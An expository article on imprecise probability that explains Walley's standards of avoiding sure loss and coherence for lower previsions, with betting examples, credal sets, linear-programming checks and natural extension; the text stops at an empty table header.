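# Avoiding Sure Loss and Coherence in Imprecise Probability

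## Gambles, prices and the betting view of belief

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory for reasoners whose uncertainty about an event cannot be expressed as a single number. Its best-known form comes from the statistician Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Walley describes a reasoner by the prices at which it would buy and sell uncertain rewards, and he sets two standards for those prices. The weaker one, avoiding sure loss, requires that no combination of the bets the reasoner accepts loses in every outcome. The stronger one, coherence, also requires each price to take account of everything the other prices imply. A reasoner that violates only coherence does not face a certain loss, so the argument "obey this rule or lose money for certain" supports avoiding sure loss, but coherence needs some other defence.

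### Gambles and tickets

The theory starts from a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. A gamble assigns a reward, which may be negative, to each outcome, and the rewards must be bounded. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda uses the example of a television contestant, Jack, who draws one ball from an urn. A green ball wins him 10,000 euros, a red ball 5,000 and a black ball nothing. If Jack pays x euros for the draw, the purchase is itself a gamble, with rewards of 10,000 − x, 5,000 − x and −x. Adding the rewards of several purchases for each outcome gives the combined gamble.

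The rewards come in units of linear utility, so each further unit is worth as much to the reasoner as the one before, and the reasoner neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. Money only approximates this. Miranda gives Jack 50,000 euros of earlier winnings purely so that the sums at stake are modest compared with what he owns. Very small stakes also cause trouble. Frank Ramsey, who sketched a betting argument for the laws of probability in 1926, mentioned people's "reluctance to bother with trifles". But the restriction to moderate stakes barely limits the theory. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) point out in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* that one can cap all gains and losses in advance, at any level, without changing which prices are coherent. If a combination of bets is certain to lose 100, the same combination at a hundredth of the size is certain to lose 1.

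The simplest gamble is a ticket that pays 1 if some event occurs and 0 if it does not. The more a reasoner would pay for the ticket, the more likely it considers the event. The betting view of belief defines a probability as a reasoner's disposition to trade at certain prices.

### Buying prices and selling prices

The lower prevision of a gamble is the supremum of the prices at which the reasoner will buy it, and the upper prevision is the infimum of the prices at which the reasoner will sell it. If Jack's lower prevision is 5,000, he is committed to paying 4,999.99, but he may or may not pay exactly 5,000. When the gamble is a ticket on an event, the two prices are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

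Suppose Jack knows that the urn holds no black balls but knows nothing else about the mix. He can safely pay up to 5,000 euros for the draw. If he is cautious he will pay no more, since all the balls might be red. Now suppose he has drawn a ball but not yet looked at it, and can sell the unknown prize to another contestant. He can safely sell at any price above 10,000, but any price below that would lose him money if all the balls were green. Between 5,000 and 10,000 he is not committed to buying or selling.

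Miranda distinguishes two sources of such a gap. One is indeterminacy, where the reasoner has thin or conflicting information and no settled preference between the options. The other is incompleteness, where a more exact opinion might be available but the reasoner lacks the introspection, method or computing power to find it.

The two prices are not independent. Write L(f) for the lower prevision of a gamble f and U(f) for its upper prevision. Selling f for a price m leaves the reasoner with m − f. Buying the gamble −f for the price −m also leaves it with m − f. Since these are the same transaction, the reasoner should accept both or neither, and it follows that

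U(f) = −L(−f).

In Jack's case, −f is a debt of 10,000 euros on green and 5,000 on red. He will take on this debt only if someone pays him more than 10,000, so L(−f) = −10,000 and U(f) = 10,000. For tickets, the rule means that the upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation, because a ticket on the event and a ticket on its negation together always pay exactly 1. A reasoner that pays up to 0.3 for a ticket against rain will sell a ticket on rain at anything above 0.7. A full list of buying prices therefore determines the selling prices, so most of the theory uses only lower previsions.

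### De Finetti's fair price and the Dutch book

The older scheme, from Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), builds subjective probability on betting prices and leaves no gap between buying and selling prices. It assumes, as Seamus Bradley notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Each gamble then has one fair price. The reasoner buys below it, sells above it, and is indifferent at that price. An opponent may choose the side and the size of the bet.

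A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. In the standard notation, a bettor with betting quotient q pays qS for a bet that returns the stake S if an event occurs. The bettor's net result is S − qS if the event occurs and −qS if it does not. By the ordinary Dutch book theorem, if betting quotients violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. The axioms require that no probability be negative, that a certainty have probability 1, and that the probability of either of two mutually exclusive events occurring equal the sum of their probabilities.

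Take a reasoner that buys a ticket on rain at 0.6 and a ticket on no rain at 0.6.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought at 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought at 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Either ticket might win, but together they cost 1.2 and return 1. The opponent can construct the book from the prices alone, without any opinion about the weather. If the fair prices were 0.4 each, the opponent would buy both tickets instead, and the reasoner would collect 0.8 and pay out 1. The reasoner avoids a sure loss only if the two prices sum to 1. A similar argument shows that prices must be additive. Suppose the fair prices are 0.3 for a ticket on a green ball, 0.4 for a ticket on a red ball and 0.6 for a ticket on "green or red". The opponent sells the reasoner the first two tickets for 0.7 and buys the third for 0.6. The payouts cancel, so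 the reasoner loses 0.1 whichever ball is drawn.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse of the theorem in 1955. They showed that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. The converse matters because the theorem would give only weak support for the axioms if people who obeyed them were just as exposed to a sure loss.

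De Finetti called prices "coherent" if they admit no Dutch book. Walley uses the word for a stricter condition, because he does not require a reasoner to buy and sell at the same price. Suppose a reasoner's other bets together amount to buying a certain ticket at 0.5, while its stated fair price for that ticket is 0.4. It has overlooked a consequence of its own prices. Under de Finetti's scheme it must also sell the ticket at 0.4, so it loses 0.1 for certain. Every oversight of this kind leads to a Dutch book, so ruling out Dutch books also rules out these oversights. Without the obligation to sell at 0.4, the oversight no longer causes a sure loss, and a stricter condition is needed to exclude it.

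### Smith, Williams and Walley

Jacob Bernoulli considered non-additive probabilities in 1713, and John Maynard Keynes argued in the 1920s that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked. The line of work that leads to Walley starts later, with C. A. B. Smith's paper *Consistency in Statistical Inference and Decision* (1961). Smith replaced the single fair price with two one-sided prices. In his scheme, a person bets on an event at any price below its lower probability, bets against it at any price above its upper probability, and may abstain in between. De Finetti's scheme is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

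In the rain example, suppose the reasoner's buying price for each ticket is 0.4, which makes each selling price 0.6. An opponent who wants to buy both tickets must pay more than 1.2 for a certain return of 1, and one who sells both receives less than 0.8 and pays out 1, so neither has a Dutch book. The reasoner with buying prices of 0.6 still faces a sure loss. Dropping the fair price thus rules out Dutch books against buying prices that are too low, but not against those that are too high.

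Smith stayed close to the classical theory. In his summary of the paper, he described "medial personal probabilities" that obey the usual laws but are specified only to within intervals. He kept Bayes's theorem for inference and the maximising of expected utility for decisions. Looking back in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, Smith (1977) said the work had relaxed the assumptions from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived exact probabilities. He thought, modestly, that this had not greatly affected the results. In light of the later theory, Vicig and Seidenfeld class the paper as a transitional work.

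Peter Williams went much further in a 1975 technical report at the University of Sussex. He gave upper and lower prices to gambles generally, extended the scheme to bets that are called off unless some condition holds, and proved the theorem that links such prices to sets of probabilities. The report was not published until 2007, but de Finetti read it in the 1970s. Williams recalled in an interview that de Finetti found it too closely connected to "formal logic". Walley developed these ideas into a full theory of statistical reasoning in his 1991 book, and named de Finetti, Smith and Williams in the preface among the main influences. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) acknowledged that lower previsions may still carry too little information for some purposes.

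### Credal sets

Williams's theorem means the same reasoner can also be described by a credal set, which is a set of probabilities that together represent one state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion. Given a list of lower previsions, the matching credal set contains every probability whose expectations are at least as high as those prices. If the reasoner is coherent, its buying price for a gamble is the lowest expectation that any probability in the set assigns to the gamble, and its selling price is the highest.

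Suppose a reasoner knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 2/3 and 1, so its credal set contains every probability in that range. A ticket on heads has a buying price of 2/3 and a selling price of 1, and a ticket on tails has prices of 0 and 1/3. A gamble that wins 3 on heads and loses 3 on tails has an expectation of 6p − 3 when the chance of heads is p, so its buying price is 1 and its selling price is 3. If the reasoner learned that the chance of heads was exactly 2/3, the set would shrink to one probability, and each gamble's buying and selling prices would be equal. If it knew nothing about the bias, its prices for heads would be 0 and 1, and it would not buy a ticket on heads at any positive price.

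With a coin, the prices of tickets determine the price of every other gamble, but with three or more outcomes they may not. Suppose an urn holds six balls in green, red and black, with one ball of one colour, two of another and three of the third. Anna knows only this. Ben also knows that the numbers of green, red and black balls, in that order, are 1-2-3, 3-1-2 or 2-3-1. Both price a ticket on any single colour at 1/6 to buy and 1/2 to sell, and they also agree on every ticket for two colours. But they differ on a gamble that pays 0 on green, 1 on red and 2 on black. Anna's lowest expectation is 2/3, which occurs with three green balls, two red and one black. Ben can rule that mixture out, so his lowest expectation is 5/6. Because ticket prices do not always reflect such differences, Walley's theory prices gambles first and treats probabilities of events as a special case.

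The set can mean either that a single correct probability exists and the reasoner does not know which it is, or that no single probability describes the reasoner's opinion, however carefully anyone examines it. De Finetti and Savage, replying to Smith in 1962, allowed only the first reading. They compared an interval of probabilities to the area of a triangle when only its longest and shortest sides are given. The area is known only to lie between two bounds, but the triangle still has a definite area. Walley allows both readings. A given set leads to the same prices on either one, so we can apply the standards of avoiding sure loss and coherence without choosing between them.

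### The package principle

Any argument that adds bets together assumes the package principle: a reasoner that accepts each of several bets also accepts them together. The reasoner in the rain example accepted a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain, and the sure loss appears only when someone adds the two. Miranda makes the principle one of the theory's three starting points, in the form that any positive linear combination of acceptable transactions is acceptable. The other two are harder to dispute: a reasoner refuses a transaction that loses in every outcome, and a reasoner that accepts one transaction also accepts any other that pays more in every outcome.

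The principle can fail when the bets are in money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has 4 dollars and needs 2 of them for the bus home. He might stake 2 dollars on either of two wagers for the chance to buy a newspaper, but refuse to take both because he could lose both and have to walk. The usual fix is to state the bets in linear utility, so that a second loss is no worse than the first. This handles the bus fare case, but it assumes that the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts, which is most of what the principle claims. Also, a bookmaker cannot pay out in utility.

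The principle holds automatically for a reasoner that accepts a bet exactly when every probability in its credal set gives the bet a positive expectation. Because expectations add, such a reasoner must accept the sum of any two bets it accepts. This supports the principle less than it seems to, because the reasoner already values bets by their expectations, and the betting argument was supposed to give a reason for doing so.

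## Avoiding sure loss

Walley's weaker standard rules out certain losses like the one in the rain example, for every finite combination of gambles on which the reasoner has put a price. Those gambles form the domain, which may hold two tickets or infinitely many. The reasoner's lower previsions avoid sure loss if, for every finite choice of gambles f₁, …, fₙ from the domain,

sup { [f₁(ω) − L(f₁)] + … + [fₙ(ω) − L(fₙ)] } ≥ 0,

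where the supremum runs over all outcomes ω. Each bracket is the net result of buying one gamble at its lower prevision, and the sum is the net result of the whole package. The condition requires that every such package at least breaks even in its best case, or comes as close to breaking even as one likes.

The same gamble may appear in the list several times, so the condition already covers whole-number stakes. Many authors allow any non-negative stakes λ₁, …, λₙ instead, which gives an equivalent condition. If a package with such stakes loses at least some fixed positive amount everywhere, then moving each stake to a nearby fraction barely changes the loss, because gambles are bounded. Multiplying the new stakes by their common denominator gives a package with whole-number stakes that also loses everywhere.

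### From a failed inequality to a certain loss

Since a reasoner is committed only to buying below its lower previsions, it takes one more step to get from a failed inequality to purchases that it actually accepts. Suppose that the best case of some package is a loss of c, where c is greater than 0. An opponent offers each of the n gambles at a discount δ, so that fᵢ costs L(fᵢ) − δ. The discounts improve the total by nδ, and in every outcome the reasoner ends up with at most

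−c + nδ.

If the opponent sets δ = c/(n + 1), this equals −δ. Every price lies strictly below the corresponding lower prevision, so the reasoner accepts each purchase. By the package principle, it also accepts them all together, so it loses at least δ whatever happens.

In Miranda's example, Jack, the television contestant, values his draw from the urn at 5,000 euros. The host then offers a second prize on the same ball, worth 9,000 euros on black, 5,000 on red and nothing on green, and Jack values it at 5,500. The two prizes together cost 10,500 euros and return 10,000 on green or red and 9,000 on black, so Jack loses at least 500 euros, and c is 500. With a discount of about 167 euros on each prize, Jack accepts both and still loses at least that much.

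Conversely, if the inequality holds, no finite set of purchases at prices below the lower previsions can lose at least a fixed positive amount in every outcome, because these purchases do even better than the package in the formula. But the inequality allows a best case of exactly zero, so it doesn't rule out a partial loss, where a package breaks even in one outcome and loses in all the others. With infinitely many outcomes, it also allows a gamble with a price of 0 that loses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This gamble loses in every outcome, but the losses get arbitrarily close to zero.

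A sure loss also commits the reasoner to buying any gamble at any price, even if no one exploits the loss. Suppose the reasoner accepts a package that loses at least δ in every outcome. It must then accept any positive multiple of that package, and anything that pays more than such a multiple in every outcome. Buying any gamble at any price pays more than a large enough multiple of the package, so the reasoner must accept that purchase too, much as every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Miranda concludes that one should check for sure loss before drawing any other inference from a set of prices.

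### Three tickets on pairs

In the rain example it is easy to see that the prices are too high. With other sets of prices, the sure loss is hard to see until someone finds the right combination of tickets. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c. The reasoner prices a ticket on any single outcome at 0, a ticket on any pair at 0.7, a ticket that always pays at 1, and a ticket that never pays at 0.

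These prices are monotone, meaning that a ticket never costs less than another that pays in fewer outcomes. They are also superadditive, so if two events exclude each other, a ticket on "either" costs at least as much as the two separate tickets together. For instance, the ticket on "a or b" costs 0.7, while the tickets on a and b cost 0 in total. But an opponent can sell the reasoner all three pair tickets.

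| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "a or b", bought at 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Ticket on "b or c", bought at 0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Ticket on "a or c", bought at 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The three tickets together cost 2.1 but always pay 2, because every outcome belongs to exactly two pairs. The reasoner is committed to paying 0.69 for each ticket, and at that price the tickets cost 2.07 and the loss is 0.07. Buying only two of the tickets would not guarantee a loss, because any two pairs share an outcome, and both tickets win if it occurs. Checking the prices two at a time would therefore never reveal the problem.

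The same loss appears in selling prices. A reasoner that pays up to 0.7 for "a or b" will sell a ticket on c for anything above 0.3, so an opponent can buy all three single tickets for little more than 0.9 and collect 1. A bookmaker's odds also set selling prices. At odds of 7/2, a customer stakes 2 to win 7 and gets the stake back, so the bookmaker is selling a ticket that pays 9 for a price of 2, or 0.222 per unit of payout. Nakharutai (2019), in *Linear programming algorithms for lower previsions*, shows that a bookmaker's odds avoid sure loss exactly when these unit prices add up to at least 1. Odds of 4/9 on a win, 7/2 on a draw and 8/1 on a defeat give unit prices that add up to 1.026, so they avoid sure loss. Nakharutai also found that real odds on the winner of the 2016 European football championship avoided sure loss. However, once a bookmaker added a free betting coupon for new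 customers, some combinations of bets guaranteed the customer a gain.

### One probability is enough

The pair prices fail for a reason that we can also state in terms of probabilities. A probability p belongs to the credal set only if it gives each pair a probability of at least 0.7:

p(a) + p(b) ≥ 0.7, p(b) + p(c) ≥ 0.7, p(a) + p(c) ≥ 0.7.

The probabilities sum to 1 and each appears twice in the three lines, so adding the lines gives 2 on the left and 2.1 on the right. No probability satisfies all three, so the credal set is empty. If the price of each pair falls to 2/3, exactly one probability qualifies, with 1/3 on each outcome, and at lower prices many do.

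In general, a reasoner's lower previsions avoid sure loss if and only if its credal set is non-empty. To prove the "if" direction, suppose the credal set contains some p, so that E(f) ≥ L(f) for every gamble f in the domain, where E is the expectation under p. Then each difference f − L(f) has an expectation of at least 0, and so does any sum of these differences. Since the supremum of a gamble is never below its expectation, the supremum of every such sum is also at least 0, so the lower previsions avoid sure loss.

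The other direction has to produce a probability from the mere absence of a sure loss. With finitely many outcomes and gambles, we can do this geometrically. Treat the net result of a package as a point in space, with one coordinate for each outcome. The packages that the reasoner can assemble, with any non-negative stakes, form a cone that starts at the origin. The sure losses form another region, in which every coordinate is negative. Avoiding sure loss means that the two regions do not meet. Both are convex, so by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat surface through the origin divides them. In symbols, there is a non-zero list of weights p such that

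Σ p(ω) x(ω) ≥ 0 for every package x, and Σ p(ω) y(ω) ≤ 0 for every sure loss y.

None of the weights can be negative, because if p(ω) were negative for some outcome, a sure loss that was very large in that outcome and tiny in the others would make the second sum positive. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. For a single purchase, the first inequality then becomes E(f) − L(f) ≥ 0, which is the condition for the resulting probability to belong to the credal set. With infinitely many outcomes, the proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, and the probability may be only finitely additive.

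A reasoner with imprecise prices avoids sure loss as long as its credal set has at least one member, that is, a probability distribution under which all its purchases are fair or better. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, gives an example with four outcomes in which a ticket on any pair has both a buying and a selling price of 0.5. Only equal probabilities of 0.25 fit those prices. If the reasoner also sells tickets on single outcomes at 0.20, no distribution fits, and an opponent can buy all four tickets for 0.80 and be certain to collect 1.

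### Testing prices with a linear program

Nobody could check every combination of bets one by one, but a linear program can search them all together. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it. In his 1991 book Walley gave one for this purpose. Write gᵢ for the net result fᵢ − L(fᵢ). The unknowns are the stakes λᵢ and a number α:

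minimise α, subject to Σ λᵢ gᵢ(ω) ≤ α for every outcome ω, and every λᵢ ≥ 0.

For any stakes, the smallest α allowed is the package's payoff in the best case. Betting nothing gives α = 0, so the minimum is never positive. If some stakes give a negative α, scaling them up increases the loss without limit, so the program has no minimum. In the pair example, a stake of 1 on each ticket gives −0.1 and a stake of 10 gives −1. The program's optimal value is therefore zero if the prices avoid sure loss and minus infinity if they don't.

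Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint of the first. Here the constraints correspond to outcomes, and the unknowns of the dual are the probabilities p(ω):

find p(ω) ≥ 0 with Σ p(ω) = 1 and Σ p(ω) gᵢ(ω) ≥ 0 for every i.

The dual searches for a member of the credal set, and because any member will do, it has nothing to maximise. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the search succeeds exactly when the first program has a minimum of zero. If it succeeds, the test can supply a probability that fits all the prices, and if it fails, a set of stakes that loses in every outcome. Anyone can check either result by hand.

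Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, asked which algorithm runs this test fastest. The oldest, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner of the region allowed by the constraints. In the stakes version of the problem, that region has only one corner, at zero stakes, so the method can rearrange its equations for a long time without making progress. Interior-point methods move through the middle of the region instead. Nakharutai and colleagues made the program slightly smaller by measuring every outcome against one reference outcome, and they found formulas for a valid starting point in almost all cases. They also let the algorithm stop as soon as it reaches valid stakes with a negative value, because those stakes already prove a sure loss.

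They tested the methods on randomly generated problems with between 2 and 256 gambles and between 2 and 256 outcomes, repeating each test 1,000 times. The choice of method made no tangible difference for small problems. For large ones, their improved primal-dual method, which solves both programs at once, was at least three times faster than any of the others. They published the absolute times only as graphs. The time axes in an earlier conference paper, *Efficient algorithms for checking avoiding sure loss* by Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, run from 0.0001 to 1 without a unit. If the unit is seconds, the test is quick even at the largest sizes. In that paper, the new starting point and stopping rule helped considerably when a sure loss existed, but hardly at all when there was none.

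These results come from random gambles rather than from anyone's real opinions. Each failing set contained a single overpriced gamble. The authors consider this the hardest kind of failure to detect, so other kinds should be easier. The number of outcomes is a more serious limit, since eight unrelated yes-or-no questions produce 256 outcomes and twenty produce more than a million.

### What the condition permits

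If a finite list of prices leads to a sure loss, one can always remove the sure loss by subtracting the same amount from every price. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, show how to calculate the smallest amount that works. In the pair example it is 1/30, which lowers the price of each pair to 2/3 and the price of each single ticket from 0 to −1/30. The new prices avoid sure loss, but the reasoner is no longer committed to accepting a ticket on a for free, even though a free ticket cannot lose money.

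Lowering a price can never create a sure loss, since it only makes the purchases more favourable. We can push this as far as we like. Suppose a reasoner prices every gamble at its minimum reward less 1:

L(f) = inf f − 1.

Every purchase at these prices gains at least 1 in every outcome, so no package of purchases can produce a sure loss. Yet the reasoner would pay only 4 for a guaranteed 5 and would not sell it for less than 6. The credal set contains every probability, whatever the reasoner knows about the outcomes. Subtracting 1,000 instead of 1 from each gamble's lowest payoff would also avoid sure loss.

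Prices need not be monotone either. Suppose a reasoner will buy a ticket that pays 1 on a green ball for 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 on "green or red" for 0.1. The second ticket pays whenever the first does, so it should be worth at least as much. But if green, red and black each have probability 1/3, both purchases are favourable, so the prices avoid sure loss. An opponent cannot profit from the mismatch, because the reasoner has not agreed to sell the second ticket at 0.1. If the reasoner will also buy a ticket on red for 0.3, superadditivity fails too, but the same probabilities show that the prices still avoid sure loss. Prices also need not scale with the payoff. The reasoner could price a green ticket that pays 2 at 0.1, less than the ticket that pays 1, and still avoid sure loss.

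Pelessoni and Vicig call the condition "too weak" for reasons like these, though they note that it is easier to check than coherence. They attribute the difference to the fact that avoiding sure loss combines only bets in favour of the priced gambles, while coherence also allows one bet against a priced gamble.

Avoiding sure loss sets upper limits on buying prices. The buying price of a gamble cannot exceed its highest possible reward, or buying it would be a sure loss. Nor can it exceed the selling price of the same gamble, because a reasoner that bought both f and −f would hold nothing, so L(f) and L(−f) cannot add up to more than 0. The pair tickets show that larger combinations impose further limits. But no combination sets a lower limit on buying prices, and so none sets an upper limit on selling prices. In Martin's example, a selling price of 0.5 for each single outcome avoids sure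 loss, although the reasoner's other prices fix the probability of each at 0.25. Martin considers it "silly" to interpret such a number as an upper probability.

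## Coherence and natural extension

Coherence adds the lower limit on buying prices that avoiding sure loss leaves out. It compares the price of each gamble with what the reasoner's other purchases already commit it to pay for that gamble, and requires the stated price to be at least as high. In Miranda's survey, a reasoner's lower previsions are coherent if, for all non-negative integers n and m and all gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ in the domain,

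sup { [f₁(ω) − L(f₁)] + … + [fₙ(ω) − L(fₙ)] − m[f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

Setting m = 0 removes the last term and leaves the condition for avoiding sure loss, so every coherent reasoner avoids sure loss. If m is 1 or more, the last term subtracts m purchases of f₀ at its own lower prevision. This is the only bet against a priced gamble that Pelessoni and Vicig mention, and it has the same payoff as selling f₀ m times at that price. If the supremum is negative only when m is at least 1, L(f₀) is too low, but nobody can collect the loss because the reasoner has not agreed to sell f₀ at that price.

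### A price that other commitments already raise

To see why, suppose the supremum is −c for some choice of gambles with m at least 1, and let δ = c/(n + m + 1). Moving f₀ to the other side gives, in every outcome,

[f₁ − (L(f₁) − δ)] + … + [fₙ − (L(fₙ) − δ)] + δ ≤ m[f₀ − (L(f₀) + δ)].

The brackets on the left are purchases at slightly less than the stated prices, so the reasoner accepts each of them and, by the package principle, all of them together. The right-hand side is m copies of f₀, each bought at L(f₀) + δ. It pays at least δ more than the left-hand side whatever happens, so the reasoner should accept the m copies, and therefore a single copy too. The reasoner is then already committed to paying more than L(f₀) for f₀, although L(f₀) was supposed to be the limit of what it would pay.

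The simplest failure of coherence involves no gambles other than f₀ (n = 0). The inequality then means that buying f₀ at a slightly higher price is still a sure gain. For example, the reasoner that priced every gamble at its minimum reward less 1 would pay only 4 for a guaranteed 5.

Coherence can also fail because of other purchases. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and a reasoner has lower probabilities of 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for "a or b". These prices avoid sure loss, because a probability of 1/3 for each outcome makes all three purchases favourable. But a ticket on a and a ticket on b together pay the same as a ticket on "a or b". The reasoner will spend up to 0.6 on the pair, so it should spend up to 0.6 on the single ticket. In the formula, adding the gains from the first two tickets and subtracting the gain from the third gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 in every outcome.

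Suppose an opponent offers the ticket on "a or b" at 0.5 and the reasoner declines, as it is free to do. If the opponent then offers the separate tickets at 0.29 each, the reasoner buys both and pays 0.58 for a payout it could have had for 0.5. It ends up 0.08 worse off in every outcome than if it had bought the first ticket, but this is not a sure loss, because it still gains 0.42 if a or b occurs.

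Now take a second reasoner with the same three buying prices that would also sell "a or b" at 0.5.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on a, bought at 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Ticket on b, bought at 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Ticket on "a or b", sold at 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

This reasoner is certain to lose 0.1, or an amount as close to 0.1 as the opponent likes if the reasoner trades only at prices slightly better than the stated ones. Both reasoners undervalue the ticket on "a or b" in the same way, but the guaranteed loss comes from the willingness to sell, which the first reasoner never expressed.

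The mismatch can also be in a selling price. Miranda (2012), in *Coherent lower previsions*, prices tickets on the winner of a tennis tournament. The buying prices are 0.45 for Federer, 0.15 for Nadal, 0.30 for Djokovic and 0.05 for anyone else, and the selling prices are 0.55, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10. The buying prices add up to 0.95 and the selling prices to 1.30, so they avoid sure loss. But buying the tickets on everyone except Nadal costs 0.80 and has the same result as selling a ticket on Nadal for 0.20. The reasoner should therefore be willing to sell the Nadal ticket for anything above 0.20, instead of requiring 0.25. The same calculation lowers the selling price for Federer to 0.50 and for Djokovic to 0.35, while the price for "anyone else" stays at 0.10.

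### Three axioms

Checking every combination of gambles is unnecessary if the reasoner has priced a rich enough set of them. Suppose the domain is a linear space, meaning that it contains every sum of its members and every multiple of them. Then lower previsions are coherent if and only if, for all gambles f and g and every number λ > 0,

- L(f) ≥ inf f,
- L(λf) = λL(f),
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

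The first axiom requires the reasoner to be willing to pay at least the minimum that a gamble can return. A reasoner who would pay no more than 4 for a guaranteed 5 breaks it. The second makes prices proportional to stakes, so a reasoner cannot price a ticket that pays 2 below one that pays 1 on the same event. The third, superlinearity, requires the price of a package to be at least the sum of the prices of its parts. The reasoner with prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 breaks it. The price of a package may exceed the sum because two gambles can hedge each other. Someone who knows nothing about a coin would pay nothing for a ticket on heads or a ticket on tails alone, but up to 1 for the two together.

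Other familiar rules follow. If f pays at least as much as g in every outcome, then f − g is never negative, and

L(f) ≥ L(g) + L(f − g) ≥ L(g).

Under coherence, a gamble that always pays at least as much as another never has a lower price, which avoiding sure loss alone does not guarantee. Adding a fixed amount to a gamble also raises its price by exactly that amount.

The restriction to linear spaces matters because the obvious versions of these rules for events do not guarantee coherence. The three pair tickets priced at 0.7 satisfied those rules and still led to a sure loss. Together the tickets pay a constant 2, which is not a ticket on any event. If the reasoner had priced that constant too, superlinearity would have required a price of at least 2.1 for a guaranteed 2. Even without a sure loss, rules for events can miss an implied price. If each pair is priced at 0.6 and each single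 ticket at 0, the tickets on "a or b" and "a or c" cost 1.2 together and pay 2 if a occurs and 1 otherwise. That payoff equals a guaranteed 1 plus a ticket on a, so the reasoner is committed to paying up to 0.2 for the ticket on a.

A reasoner can satisfy all three coherence axioms by pricing every gamble at its minimum reward, whatever the evidence. Miranda separates the internal question of whether a set of prices is self-consistent from the external question of whether it fits the evidence, and coherence addresses only the internal one. Miranda also reports Walley's view that coherence may be too weak to characterise rational reasoning fully, and that a theory might add principles of symmetry or independence.

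### The lower envelope theorem

A reasoner avoids sure loss if its credal set has at least one member. Coherence requires more of the set. The lower envelope theorem states that lower previsions are coherent if and only if

L(f) = min { E(f) : p in the credal set } for every gamble f in the domain,

where E is the expectation under p. Each stated price has to equal the lowest expectation that any probability in the set gives the gamble. The philosopher Wheeler credits Smith with showing that coherent prices have this form, and Walley with strengthening the result into a full characterisation.

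We can derive the harder half from the result about sure loss. Suppose the reasoner would also sell one of the gambles, f₀, at L(f₀). The coherence condition for f₀ holds exactly when this enlarged list of prices avoids sure loss. If it does, some probability makes every transaction on the list fair or better. Under that probability, E(f₀) ≥ L(f₀) because buying f₀ at L(f₀) is fair or better, and E(f₀) ≤ L(f₀) because selling it at that price is too, so E(f₀) = L(f₀). Repeating the argument for each gamble shows that each price is attained by some member of the credal set.

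For the other half, suppose every price L(f) is the lowest expectation of f in the set, but the coherence condition fails. Then there is a positive amount c such that the net gain from buying f₁, …, fₙ, plus c, is never more than the net gain from buying f₀ m times. Take the probability under which f₀ has expectation L(f₀). The expected net gain from the purchases of f₀ is then zero, while that from the other purchases plus c is at least c, which is a contradiction.

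Coherence thus requires that, for each gamble in the domain, the credal set contain a probability under which buying that gamble at its stated price is exactly fair. This probability may differ between gambles. *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures* (Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni, 2023) gives an example with two outcomes, whose lower probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The credal set contains both (0.2, 0.8), which makes the first price fair, and (0.6, 0.4), which makes the second fair. In the three-ticket example, by contrast, every probability in the credal set gives at least 0.3 to a and at least 0.3 to b, and so at least 0.6 to "a or b". None of them makes the stated price of 0.4 for "a or b" fair.

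### Natural extension

When prices avoid sure loss but are incoherent, or simply do not cover a gamble that someone now offers, the reasoner can calculate what its commitments imply. The natural extension assigns to every gamble f the highest price that the existing purchases support:

N(f) = sup over stakes λᵢ ≥ 0 of inf over ω of { f(ω) − Σ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] }.

The sum is a package of purchases, in any sizes, that the reasoner already accepts. For a given package, the infimum is the highest price μ at which buying f still pays at least as much as the package in every outcome. Since the reasoner accepts the package, or one as close to it as we like, it should pay any price below μ for f. The supremum over all choices of gambles and sizes then gives the price from the best package.

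If the stated prices avoid sure loss, N is the lowest coherent set of prices on all gambles that is at least as high as the stated ones. It agrees with every stated price exactly when those prices are already coherent. Any other coherent extension adds opinions the reasoner has not expressed. N(f) equals the lowest expectation of f over the credal set. With finitely many gambles and outcomes, these two descriptions of N(f) form a pair of linear programs, much like the pair that tests for sure loss.

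In Miranda's example, Jack's first prices for his two prizes led to a sure loss, so he revises them. He will pay up to 5,000 euros for the first prize (10,000 on green, 5,000 on red) and up to 4,000 for the second (5,000 on red, 9,000 on black). He will also sell the second to Kate, the runner-up, for anything above 6,000 but not for less.

| | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
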